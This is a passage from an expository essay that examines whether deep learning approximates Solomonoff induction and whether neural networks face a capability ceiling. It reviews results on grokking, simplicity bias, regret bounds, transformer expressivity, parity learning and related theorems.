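The cause was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once both solutions fit the training data, the network settles on the one that needs smaller weights. Boursier and colleagues (2026) developed this into a general theory of grokking, in which a network first fits its data and then drifts slowly towards the smallest weights that still fit. Other researchers found comparable algorithms in networks trained on other mathematical groups. But the choice of algorithm is less stable than the first results suggested. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that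 small changes to the network or its starting weights can make it learn a different method of modular addition, or several methods that run side by side.

In grokking, then, a network replaces a long description of its data with a short one. It does so on a task with a neat solution, under strong pressure that the experimenters applied deliberately. Furman accepts that nobody knows how far the explanation extends beyond this setting.

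### Algorithms in larger networks

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network trained on more than a million photographs. Its early layers detect edges and textures, and later layers combine these into parts of objects. A unit that detects cars takes its input from units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies, and responds most strongly when these are in the right places. Many detectors share the same edges and curves, much as programs share subroutines. In language models, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found small circuits called induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. These circuits form abruptly during training, at the same time as the model gets much better at learning from its prompt.

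Such findings cover only pieces of these networks. Furman says that clean and complete explanations are very rare, and that existing tools usually explain a small part of what happens in real language models, which he attributes to the tools. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the chip of an old games machine. They recorded from its transistors and disabled them one at a time, but failed to discover how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. The comparison shows that messy weights don't prove a network contains no program, but it isn't evidence that the network contains one.

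Furman also points out that networks with different architectures, trained on the same task, often converge on internal representations that a simple linear transformation can map onto one another. If only a few good programs for a task exist, different searches should find similar ones. He acknowledges that the similarity could instead come from gradient descent, which all the networks share.

### Is there an Occam's razor before training?

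Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias in a setting small enough to study in detail. Their networks take 7 bits as input and answer 0 or 1. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so a table of 128 answers describes everything such a network does, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible tables. The researchers drew weights at random, without any training, and recorded which tables came up. They measured each table's complexity with Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to chunks that have occurred before. Simple tables came up far more often than complicated ones.

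The preference for simplicity has to be strong, because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. There are roughly 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*. If each had a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*/2), their combined probability would be proportional to 2^*K* × 2^(−*K*/2) = 2^(*K*/2), which grows with *K*, so almost every draw would be complicated. For simple functions to keep a substantial share, the probability of each function has to fall about as fast as 2^(−*K*). The weights in Solomonoff induction fall at this rate, and Mingard and colleagues found about the same rate.

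They could also weaken the bias toward simple functions by starting a network with a wider spread of weights. This puts the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which slightly different inputs lead to very different outputs. After training on half of the 128 cases, ordinary networks predicted the other half well when the target was simple. Chaotic networks with the same architecture did much worse on the same targets. Neither kind did well when the target was complicated.

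The study also provides evidence on whether ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every hypothesis and updates those probabilities using the data. By combining the probabilities from the random draws with the fit to the training data, Mingard and colleagues accurately predicted which functions gradient descent would find.

The measure of complexity is open to criticism. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that methods of the Lempel–Ziv type detect repetition, which is only one way for a string to be simple. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but they contain no repetition that such a method could exploit. A network could therefore favour compressible tables without favouring short programs in general. These two preferences are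 hard to tell apart on tables of only 128 bits, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish them.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A network can also imitate Solomonoff induction more literally. Training produces a predictor, and the induction takes place afterwards, when the trained network reads a new sequence and predicts how it continues. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) generated random programs for a universal computer, ran each for a limited time, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Li and Teng's result about weighted mixtures implies that the predictor with the lowest average loss on such data is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

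They tested five architectures, including transformers and older recurrent networks, on sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks generally predicted better. Networks trained only on program output also transferred some of their skill to other families of sequences, such as those from statistical sources with a short memory. Nobody can calculate the exact loss of Solomonoff induction, so the experiment could not measure how close the networks came to it.

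Cowsik and colleagues (2026) have since extended the idea by letting the generator of programs evolve together with the network, and Shaw and colleagues (2026) by training a network to follow a related principle that balances the length of a hypothesis against its fit to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues add a point that favours Furman. Training on program output determines a network's behaviour only on sequences it has seen, so in principle the network could do anything on other sequences. If it does well on them, the architecture and training method must have supplied some of the right bias.

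The success still shows that networks can learn to act somewhat like Solomonoff induction when deliberately trained to. Ordinary language models learn from human text, and Wan and Mei claimed in 2025 that this next-word training also approximates Solomonoff's prior. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the programs one can build from the language model already account for nearly all of the weight in the full mixture, which is most of what anyone would want to prove.

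### A test on language models

Zenil and colleagues tested whether existing language models satisfy a regret bound, as Solomonoff induction does. They listed 177,591 simple programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a pattern of up to five digits, and others calculate each digit from the one or two before it. They gave short programs more weight, as Solomonoff induction does. For comparison, they used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which ignores order and predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never do worse than the code by more than log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits, however long the sequence.

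The experiment covered 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and measured each model's worst result on such sequences. After 24 digits the best model trailed the rival by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. Guessing blindly among three digits would lose 38 bits in total, and the rival must lose at least 5.6. The median model therefore lost more than 42 bits on its worst sequence, which is worse than blind guessing, so it must have assigned high probability to wrong predictions.

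The limit of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary, since it follows from the choice of 0.10 as the rival's weight. Solomonoff induction's own bound for this rival could easily be larger. Whether the gap stops growing is more informative. Over 256 digits, the gap for the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the rival a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. For other models the gap kept growing, which could not continue indefinitely for a predictor with a regret bound against this rival.

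The test is also unusual for a language model. The models saw bare digits with no explanation, and the authors discarded any probability a model gave to anything but 0, 1 or 2, which in one case was as much as 83%. All the models were much smaller than the leading ones. But a small network that the authors trained on samples from this class of programs also trailed the rival, by 112 bits, and was still falling about 5 bits further behind with each digit. Training a network on the output of programs evidently does not guarantee that it meets the bound.

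A further experiment in the same paper is less informative. Several predictors saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits alone got 54% right, and a mixture of programs weighted by length got 65%. But the mixture also had a list of candidate programs to choose from. A mixture that gave all the matching candidates equal weight did best, with 75%, so the advantage over the transformer did not come from favouring short programs.

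### Bushnaq's attempt at a proof

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has tried to show that Bayesian learning over a network's weights amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, time and memory. He outlined the full argument in an early sketch. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves part of it and states the rest as conjectures. The argument goes from programs to weights in four steps.

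1. Take all strings of, say, 100 bits and treat each as an equally likely program. A program that needs only 10 bits ignores the other 90, so 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or 1 in 1,024, run it. Short programs get more weight even though nobody has written a preference for them into the method.
2. Stop every program after a fixed time, and limit its memory. A computer can now carry out the method, and the regret bound still holds against every program that fits within the limits.
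3. Replace the strings with settings of a network's weights. Treat all settings within a large box as equally likely.
4. Pick any setting *w*\* and measure the share of the box in which the network's predictions are almost the same as at *w*\*. This share plays the role that 2^(−length) plays for programs.

The result is a regret bound for a network. Let ε be the largest difference, in bits per prediction, that still counts as "almost the same", and let *C* be −log₂ of the share. Over *N* examples,

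expected loss of the Bayesian learner ≤ expected loss of *w*\* + *C* + *N* × ε

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and one good solution depends on only 20 of them, each of which must fall within a particular 1/1,024 of its range. The other 980 can have any value. The solution then fills a share of (1/1,024)²⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the box, so *C* is 200 bits. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the solution by at most 200 + 100 = 300 bits, or 0.03 bits per example. If a solution depended on 900 weights with the same precision, *C* would be 9,000 bits and the bound would be 0.91 bits per example, which is nearly useless for yes-or-no answers. A network with many weights can therefore still contain a hypothesis that is simple in the sense that it leaves most of the weights free.

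Measuring a solution by its volume is an idea from singular learning theory, which AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks. The theory describes how fast the volume shrinks as the allowed loss, ε, falls. Take a single weight *w* between −1 and 1. A loss of *w*² stays below 1/10,000 in 1% of the range, while a loss of *w*⁴ does so in 10% of it. The flatter valley therefore has ten times the volume and takes 3.3 fewer bits to specify. In general, the number of bits grows as λ × log₂(1/ε), where λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity.

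Singular learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, but Bushnaq's bound does not. It would cover, for example, a classifier that learned to recognise animals outdoors and then had to recognise them indoors. Without the assumption, he has to compare predictions on every possible input instead of averaging over typical ones, which makes *C* larger.

The bound is informative only if some setting of the weights predicts well. Bushnaq observes that this seems to hold for many real problems, but says he does not know why. The proof also applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it cannot by itself show that networks resemble Solomonoff induction and polynomials don't. Such a resemblance would require *C* to match program length.

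Bushnaq states two conjectures about the match. The first is that a mixture of programs predicts about as well as a Bayesian network learner, apart from a penalty for describing the network. He thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate a network. The second, which Furman's premise depends on, is that a Bayesian network learner predicts about as well as a mixture of programs. Bushnaq expects this to be false for networks in general, since many cannot simulate a universal computer. Transformers can if they write out intermediate steps and read them back, and he had hoped this would be enough.

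So far he has not managed to prove it even for them. The proof requires that the weights a program doesn't need can take any value without disturbing the computation, and a transformer with this property is hard to build. His attempts always end with the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than 1. If the factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would have a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The network would still favour short programs, but its regret could grow to twice the program's length, whereas the regret of a proper mixture is at most the program's length.

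Even a complete proof would concern Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* discusses the talk in which Bushnaq presented the idea, and a reply to that discussion objects that the two are basically different learning algorithms because gradient descent is local. Bushnaq regards ordinary training as an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes less computation, and accepts that it cannot learn everything Bayesian learning can. The results of Mingard and colleagues suggest that the approximation is good for functions of 7 bits, but nobody can check whether it is good for a language model, because nobody can carry out the Bayesian calculation for one.

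### Small weights and short programs

A different theorem connects program length with weight decay. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and have limited-precision weights and unlimited working memory. Such networks can run any program. The theorem concerns the smallest total weight a network needs to compute a given function, measured in units of the smallest possible step in a weight. As the function's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, increases, this total approaches *K* / log₂ *K*.

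The proof works in both directions. A network can be written as a program that lists the positions and values of its nonzero weights. A program can be written as a network that stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, with a fixed part that reads the pattern and runs the program. Each weight has only a few possible values, so most of its information lies in its position. For a program of a million bits, log₂ *K* is about 20, so each nonzero weight carries about 20 bits and the network needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights.

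So if weight decay has the right strength, the best possible weights compress the data about as well as the best single program. This is the closest link yet between a standard training technique and Kolmogorov complexity. But the result covers only the best possible weights, and Musat does not discuss whether training would find them. The right strength of weight decay also depends on how complex the best solution is, which nobody knows in advance.

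Musat then asked whether random weights in such networks favour short programs, as they do in Mingard's small networks without loops. They do not if one draws the weights independently of one another and makes the network ever larger. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a small total weight falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network produces any output. Other ways of choosing random weights might work better, so the question remains open.

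Loops affect what counts as simple. A few lines of code can print a million digits of π by repeating the same steps. A network without loops needs separate parts for each repetition, so its natural measure of simplicity is closer to circuit size than to program length. Arthur Jacot has proved that, under certain assumptions, a particular measure of the size of the weights in a common type of network without loops tracks the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. A language model can loop by writing out its reasoning and reading it back, but within a single step it has a fixed number of layers. Deep learning could therefore have a useful simplicity bias that still differs from that of Solomonoff induction.

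### What is a program in a space of weights, and how does training find it?

Furman identifies two gaps in his own argument. One is that nobody has defined what it means for a network to contain a program. The definition must refer to the network's weights, because different programs can compute the same function. A table of all 12,769 sums and the trigonometric method, for example, are plainly different programs, but they give identical answers. Referring to the weights is difficult because they vary continuously, while programs are discrete. If the weights change gradually from implementing one program to implementing another that lacks one of its subroutines, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, and there is no point at which the subroutine clearly disappears.

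He sees a clue in weights that can change without affecting what the network does. For example, if a unit never becomes active, the network behaves exactly as if the unit were not there. So a network can act like a smaller one in some regions of weight space and like a larger one in others. Singular learning theory studies such regions, but nobody has yet used it to define a space of programs for realistic networks.

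The other unexplained point is how gradient descent could find short programs so quickly. The loss doesn't include program length, so something else must make the optimiser favour simple programs. Known methods of searching through programs, such as Levin's, take exponential time, whereas gradient descent trains networks with billions of weights in months. If gradient descent is approximating Solomonoff induction, it relies on some property of real problems or of networks that theorists have not identified.

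Furman guesses that simpler programs lie on the way to more complicated ones. Gradient descent could then build a program piece by piece, with each piece lowering the loss, instead of trying whole programs one after another. This would fit the fact that networks often learn in stages. He calls the idea speculative and imprecise. The random-search experiments show that the simplicity bias on small problems doesn't require gradient descent. But they don't explain gradient descent's speed, because random search is hopeless on large problems.

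### Is the thesis more than a truism?

A commenter on Furman's post, who had a background in program synthesis, complained that its only point seemed to be that programs can be seen as fancy curves. Every program computes a function, so a search for functions is trivially a search for programs. Furman replied that he was making a different claim. He holds that deep learning searches a space containing practically every efficient program, and that its bias towards simple programs makes such a large space practical to search. Polynomial regression also searches for functions, but only within a narrow family chosen in advance.

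Part of the dispute was over the term "program synthesis", which has been the name of a research field for some sixty years. The commenter had read the post as a claim about that field's methods. When he reread it with "Solomonoff induction" in place of the term, he wondered who would disagree. He would expect networks to find fairly simple solutions with a good deal of shared structure, though not the simplest ones. Furman answered that many people do disagree, and that even among those who accept the idea informally, few think anyone could make it precise.

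The thesis is not a truism, because training might have found only lookup tables. But the version that the commenter found obvious, that networks tend towards fairly simple and modular solutions, is weaker than the premise Furman needs. His premise has to imply something like the regret bound, and Sterkenburg showed that this bound does not come from a bias towards simplicity. A learner can have that bias and still fall further and further behind a rival, as several of the language models did in the test by Zenil and colleagues.

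Researchers have shown the resemblance in toy settings, where they can read the learned algorithm from the weights or count every possible function. For large models the evidence is suggestive at best. They contain recognisable pieces of algorithms, and they perform well on new data in a way that seems to require some bias towards simplicity, but they mostly failed the one direct test of the regret bound. No one has proved the premise in general, and Bushnaq expects the part of his programme that would most support it to fail for many kinds of network.

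## If the resemblance holds, does it follow that there is no ceiling?

Even if deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, Furman's conclusion still depends on the unstated premise that an approximation to a learner without a ceiling has no ceiling either. That premise is false as a general rule.

A predictor can approximate Solomonoff induction very closely and still have a ceiling. One example is a predictor that copies Solomonoff induction's probabilities exactly, except that it never goes above 99% or below 1%. On most data the two would be hard to tell apart. But on an endless run of 1s, Solomonoff induction's loss per symbol falls towards zero, while the copy's loss never drops below −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits per symbol.

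A network's disadvantage against any rival has two parts:

network's loss − rival's loss = (network's loss − ideal's loss) + (ideal's loss − rival's loss)

The regret bound implies that the second part falls to zero per symbol as the data grow, but it doesn't limit the first part. There is no ceiling if the first part also shrinks to zero as developers add parameters, data and computation, but there is one if it settles at 0.0145 bits.

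Some flaws matter less as a learner sees more data. If a transformer's total regret were twice a program's length, as Bushnaq's unfinished proofs would allow, its average regret per symbol would still fall toward zero as the number of symbols grew. But a learner that gave some useful program no weight, however large the learner was, would never predict as well as that program. Nobody has proved which kind of flaw real networks have.

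### From good prediction to ability

Even if there is no ceiling on how much a network's loss can improve, the network could still lack particular abilities, because the guarantee covers only the average loss. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million, and a model without it has a loss 10 bits higher on each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by 0.00001 bits per token. If the shortest program with the skill is a million bits long, the bound on regret per token falls to 0.00001 bits only after 100 billion tokens.

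The best prediction of a text is also not always the best answer to a question. If 30% of writers get a certain calculation wrong, an ideal predictor of their writing gives the wrong answers a probability of 30%. But predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a predictor that sees only the product has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Training on human text therefore doesn't limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't guarantee any particular ability either. Developers try to close the gap between predicting text and answering correctly with later training, which the regret bound does not cover.

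Furman concludes that there is no known reason to expect a ceiling. That would be true even if there were a ceiling nobody had discovered, so it is evidence against a ceiling only if people have searched hard for a reason to expect one. They have, and the theorems they found are the best test of his argument.

### Is Solomonoff induction a useful ideal?

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, the essay under which Furman made his argument, presents deep learning's success as an example of something theorists already understand in principle. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction can provide that understanding, but he starts with the case for it. Solomonoff called his theory "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Nobody can run the ideal method, but limiting the running time of its programs gives an approximation that improves as the limit rises. Machine learning might then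 progress by using more and more resources to approach a known standard.

Sterkenburg objects that every method would count as such an approximation. The theory doesn't specify which universal computer to use. For any predictor that a computer can run, even one that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability, we could design a universal computer on which that predictor is the only short, fast program. A time-limited version of Solomonoff induction on this computer would be identical to that predictor. By this standard, n-gram models also approximate Solomonoff induction.

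He also objects that, by Putnam's argument, no approximation eventually learns every computable pattern, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. The theory doesn't identify which approximations do well on limited data. The remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg wonders whether it needed so much mathematics. He would rather researchers ask what biases networks have and which data suit them. He considers the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured an interesting start on that question, but thinks the link to a universal standard adds nothing.

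The best reply to the first objection is to judge a method by how it changes with scale. If we choose one computer, such as one that runs Python, and keep raising the limits on its programs, the approximations include more and more programs. An n-gram model with a fixed window cannot keep up with them, whichever computer we choose, because it stays the same while they improve. A series of ever larger networks might keep up. Put this way, Furman's claim has real content, but it is much harder to establish, and no one has done so.

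The second objection holds against the guarantee. A defender of Furman has to argue instead that networks have a bias that fails on contrived data but suits nearly everything people want to learn.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out such a widely useful bias. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each 3 bits long, and a learner has seen the correct answer, 0 or 1, for seven of them. Two functions fit those answers, one giving 0 for the eighth input and the other giving 1. Averaged over both, any way of guessing is right half the time. David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996, showing that if all yes-or-no problems count equally, every learner averages 50% on examples it has not seen. In another version, for every learner there is a problem on which it does badly and some other learner does perfectly. These theorems apply to all learners, including people,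 and scaling up a learner does not exempt it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer that the trouble comes from counting all problems equally. Nearly all possible problems are random tables with no pattern. For example, at most 1 string in 512 has a description that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string. They prove that when labels are random, a classifier can save hardly more bits in encoding them than it takes to describe the classifier. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a 1,000-bit classifier can beat guessing by only about 0.001 bits per label.

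Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of photographs and of tables of figures. Even counting the network itself, the compressed labels usually took up far less space than random labels would. The networks' bias also suited more than one kind of data. Convolutional networks, designed for pictures, learned from records of airline delays and advertising clicks that the researchers had rearranged into images.

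GPT-3 gave simple sequences of numbers exponentially higher probabilities than complicated ones, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. This is some evidence that networks come closer to the ideal as they grow, although a stronger preference for simplicity does not necessarily mean smaller regret.

The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore no reason to expect a ceiling on real problems. But this reply depends on the empirical observation that the problems people care about tend to have short descriptions. Sterkenburg could accept the reply, since it specifies a bias and the kind of data that suits it. The reply also doesn't show that networks learn everything that can be learned from such data.

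### Powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could do most of what Solomonoff induction does. He allowed predictors unlimited time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes. Even so, he proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits or more.

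The proof extends Putnam's argument. The program that always contradicts a predictor is only a few bits longer than the predictor, so each predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits, the sequence it fails on must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much lower than *n*.

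Powerful predictors do exist. One that learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits needs about 1,021 bits, plus a constant.

The theorem applies to every learner that a computer can run, however large the network. The shortest description of an untrained network hardly grows with its size, because a short seed can generate all the random weights. Training does add complexity, because it puts information from the data into the weights. A network that has already learned from a large body of text is therefore a more complex predictor of whatever comes next.

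The theorem matters less in practice than it seems to, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones that nobody could compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, once *n* is large enough. For the hundredth symbol, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. This predictor is too slow to use, since it tries every program up to *n* bits long. If complexity includes running time, the theorem still holds, and it implies that a predictor must be able to do roughly as much computation as the processes it can learn to predict, so more computation raises the limit on what it can learn.

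Legg also proved that no one can identify the most powerful predictors mathematically. Any consistent set of axioms has a complexity threshold, probably around 1,000 bits. Above it, no one can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity, even if it does. He concluded that research on very general learners must eventually become mainly experimental. For some learners, then, it may never be possible to establish more than that there is no known reason to expect a ceiling.

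### Errors that no model can avoid

Several papers use arguments like Putnam's to conclude that language models will always make mistakes. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves that for any list of models that a computer can generate, there is a set of correct answers on which every model in the list, at every stage of its training, is wrong about infinitely many questions. The basic construction goes through the models in order, choosing a correct answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second question that differs from the second model's, and so on. Returning to each model infinitely often gives it infinitely many errors.

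*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Any model must fail to answer this correctly for infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a general procedure, which Turing proved impossible. The paper presents such results as ceilings on scaling.

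As they point out, these theorems don't depend on the architecture. They would apply equally to a handwritten program or to a person whom a computer could simulate, so they reveal no special weakness of deep learning. Mohsin and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the list could include every computable model. The correct answers are themselves computable, so such a list would have to include a model that gives them. Sterkenburg explains that no computer can generate a complete list. A larger model can always include the program that defeated a smaller one, but another program will then defeat the larger model.

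Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that was wrong about every question longer than a million characters, and about no others, would make infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would notice. They prove that enough good data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes. They also observe that "nobody can prove this either way" can be the correct answer to a question.

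Their proof requires some knowledge of how long questions tend to be but assumes nothing about the answers. No learner can guess arbitrary answers it has not seen, so the training data would have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask. That requirement is as remote from practice as the theorems they criticise. But they are right that those theorems do not explain the mistakes chatbots actually make.

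Mohsin and colleagues also derive errors from limited size. A model cannot store more arbitrary facts than fit in its description, and a million facts that each depend on a coin toss take up a million bits. This limit, too, applies to every learner, and scale helps directly, because a larger model can store more facts and more text covers more of them. They further argue that training on next-word prediction rewards completing patterns over inference. That would be a weakness of language models in particular, but it is a claim about how current systems behave, not a theorem about every network.

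### Functions that look random

Cryptography sets a limit more relevant to Furman's argument. A pseudorandom function depends on a short secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has only a feasible amount of computing time. Suppose a 128-bit key and a 10,000-bit cipher program generate a long stream of bits. Solomonoff induction would lose at most about 10,128 bits, plus a constant, and would then predict the rest of the stream almost perfectly. A learner with feasible resources would keep losing about 1 bit per symbol, as if it were predicting coin tosses. Trying every key would take 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, attempts.

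*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) cites the general result that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes, then no learner can learn every efficiently computable function in polynomial time. Getting round this limit would take an impractical amount of computation.

Solomonoff induction's guarantee therefore cannot fully carry over to any approximation people can run. On a well-encrypted stream, the gap between the ideal and the approximation stays at about 1 bit per symbol at any realistic scale. No other feasible learner would do better, so this ceiling is not specific to deep learning. Solomonoff induction is too high a standard, and comparing networks with other efficient learners is more informative.

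### Transformers that answer at once

By that comparison, transformers do have a weakness, because their number of layers is fixed. For example, tracking a row of five cups through a list of rearrangements seems to require one step after another. A transformer takes in the whole list at once and passes the information through, say, 100 layers. Wider layers let it do more work in parallel but do not add sequential steps.

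Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If a standard conjecture is true, the cup problem is not in this class, so any such transformer fails once the list is long enough. The same holds for working out whether one place can be reached from another along one-way streets. More training data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even with the best possible weights.

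The limit changes if the transformer can write out intermediate steps and read them back before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal found the following for an input of length *n*.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, with no known problem on which the steps help |
| About *n* | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
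| About *n*² | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results require slightly idealised transformers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, and a polynomial number of steps may take far too much compute for a large model.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers, using a version of the cup problem with 60 possible results. Models that wrote down the running result after each instruction solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased this working just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models that had learned to answer without working succeeded only on short lists, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers.

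He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The results show that these models depended on their written reasoning, but not that every possible transformer would, because the theoretical ceiling for these problems is unknown.

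A transformer with a fixed number of layers that has to answer at once thus has a ceiling. Making the model wider does not raise this ceiling. Adding layers does, and allowing enough intermediate steps removes it. The ceiling may still affect the pretraining loss, because in pretraining the model has to predict each token without first writing any steps of its own. If a text lists a thousand rearrangements and then states only the final order, the model may predict that order less well than a reader who worked through the list, even if the model could find the order by writing out the steps.

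### Parity, which gradient descent cannot find

Some functions are easy for a network to represent but extremely hard for gradient descent to find. The standard example is parity. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of *n* bits, then labels each string "odd" if the number of 1s in those positions is odd and "even" otherwise. If *n* is 3 and the secret positions are the first and third, then 101 is even, while 100 and 110 are odd.

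A nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a random one. If the correct positions are the first and third, a learner that guesses the first and second is right only when the second and third bits are equal, which happens in four of the eight strings (000, 011, 100 and 111). Any two different choices of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all strings. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but here a small step towards the right answer brings no improvement.

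In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) calculated how much the gradient depends on the secret choice. The variance of the gradient across the 2ⁿ possible choices is at most *G*²/2ⁿ, where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, so the typical difference is at most *G*/2^(*n*/2). This is *G*/32 for 10 bits, *G*/32,768 for 30 bits, and about *G*/10¹⁵ for 100 bits. Rounding errors and chance differences between batches of data easily hide such a small signal.

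In their experiment, the network had one hidden layer of 10*n* units, which is enough to represent any parity. Learning became harder as *n* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. The bound on the gradient holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network would have the same problem.

Another method solves it easily. Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be 1 for the secret positions and 0 for the rest. The three labelled strings then give three equations.

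- 100 is odd, so *v*₁ is odd, which means that *v*₁ = 1.
- 101 is even, so *v*₁ + *v*₃ is even, which means that *v*₃ = 1.
- 110 is odd, so *v*₁ + *v*₂ is odd, which means that *v*₂ = 0.

Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, does this for any *n* with slightly more than *n* examples. For 100 bits it takes roughly a million operations. Solomonoff induction would also learn the rule quickly, because *n* bits are enough to specify the secret positions.

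Parity is therefore a problem that Solomonoff induction and an efficient algorithm can both learn, but that gradient descent in practice cannot. The limit applies to methods that learn from approximate gradients. More computation can overcome it, but the amount needed grows exponentially, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible parity functions. The returns to computation are very slow rather than zero, but for 100 bits the limit is effectively a ceiling.

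It is less clear how often real problems resemble parity. Parity is hard to learn because the positions are secret, and a suitable network can learn it if they are known in advance. Intermediate feedback also helps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of a set of pictures, each of which showed a line sloping up or down. Networks given feedback on each line did better after 2,500 training steps than networks given feedback only on the final answer did after 20,000, and the gap grew rapidly with the number of pictures.

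A trained model can also get around the theorem, which limits only what gradient descent can learn directly from the labels. A language model that has learned about Gaussian elimination from textbooks can write a program for it and run the program on the examples.

### A network that can imitate any efficient learner

Gradient descent can even learn parity if the network starts with the right weights. More generally, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if some algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples in polynomial time, then a network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately, using gradient descent on one example at a time.

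Their proof turns the network into a computer.

1. Some of the weights serve as memory. The others form circuits that carry out the steps of the algorithm.
2. When an example arrives, the circuits combine it with the contents of the memory and work out what the algorithm would store next.
3. The design of the circuits ensures that the gradient changes only the memory weights that need to change, so each training step writes the new contents into memory.
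4. After enough examples, the network gives the answers that the algorithm would give.

Gradient descent changes nothing when the network's prediction is already correct, so the network would learn nothing from some of the examples. Abbe and Sandon add random bits to the input to keep this from distorting what the network learns. The initial weights do not depend on the function to be learned, and the same weights can serve for every problem that some algorithm can learn within a given polynomial limit on time and data.

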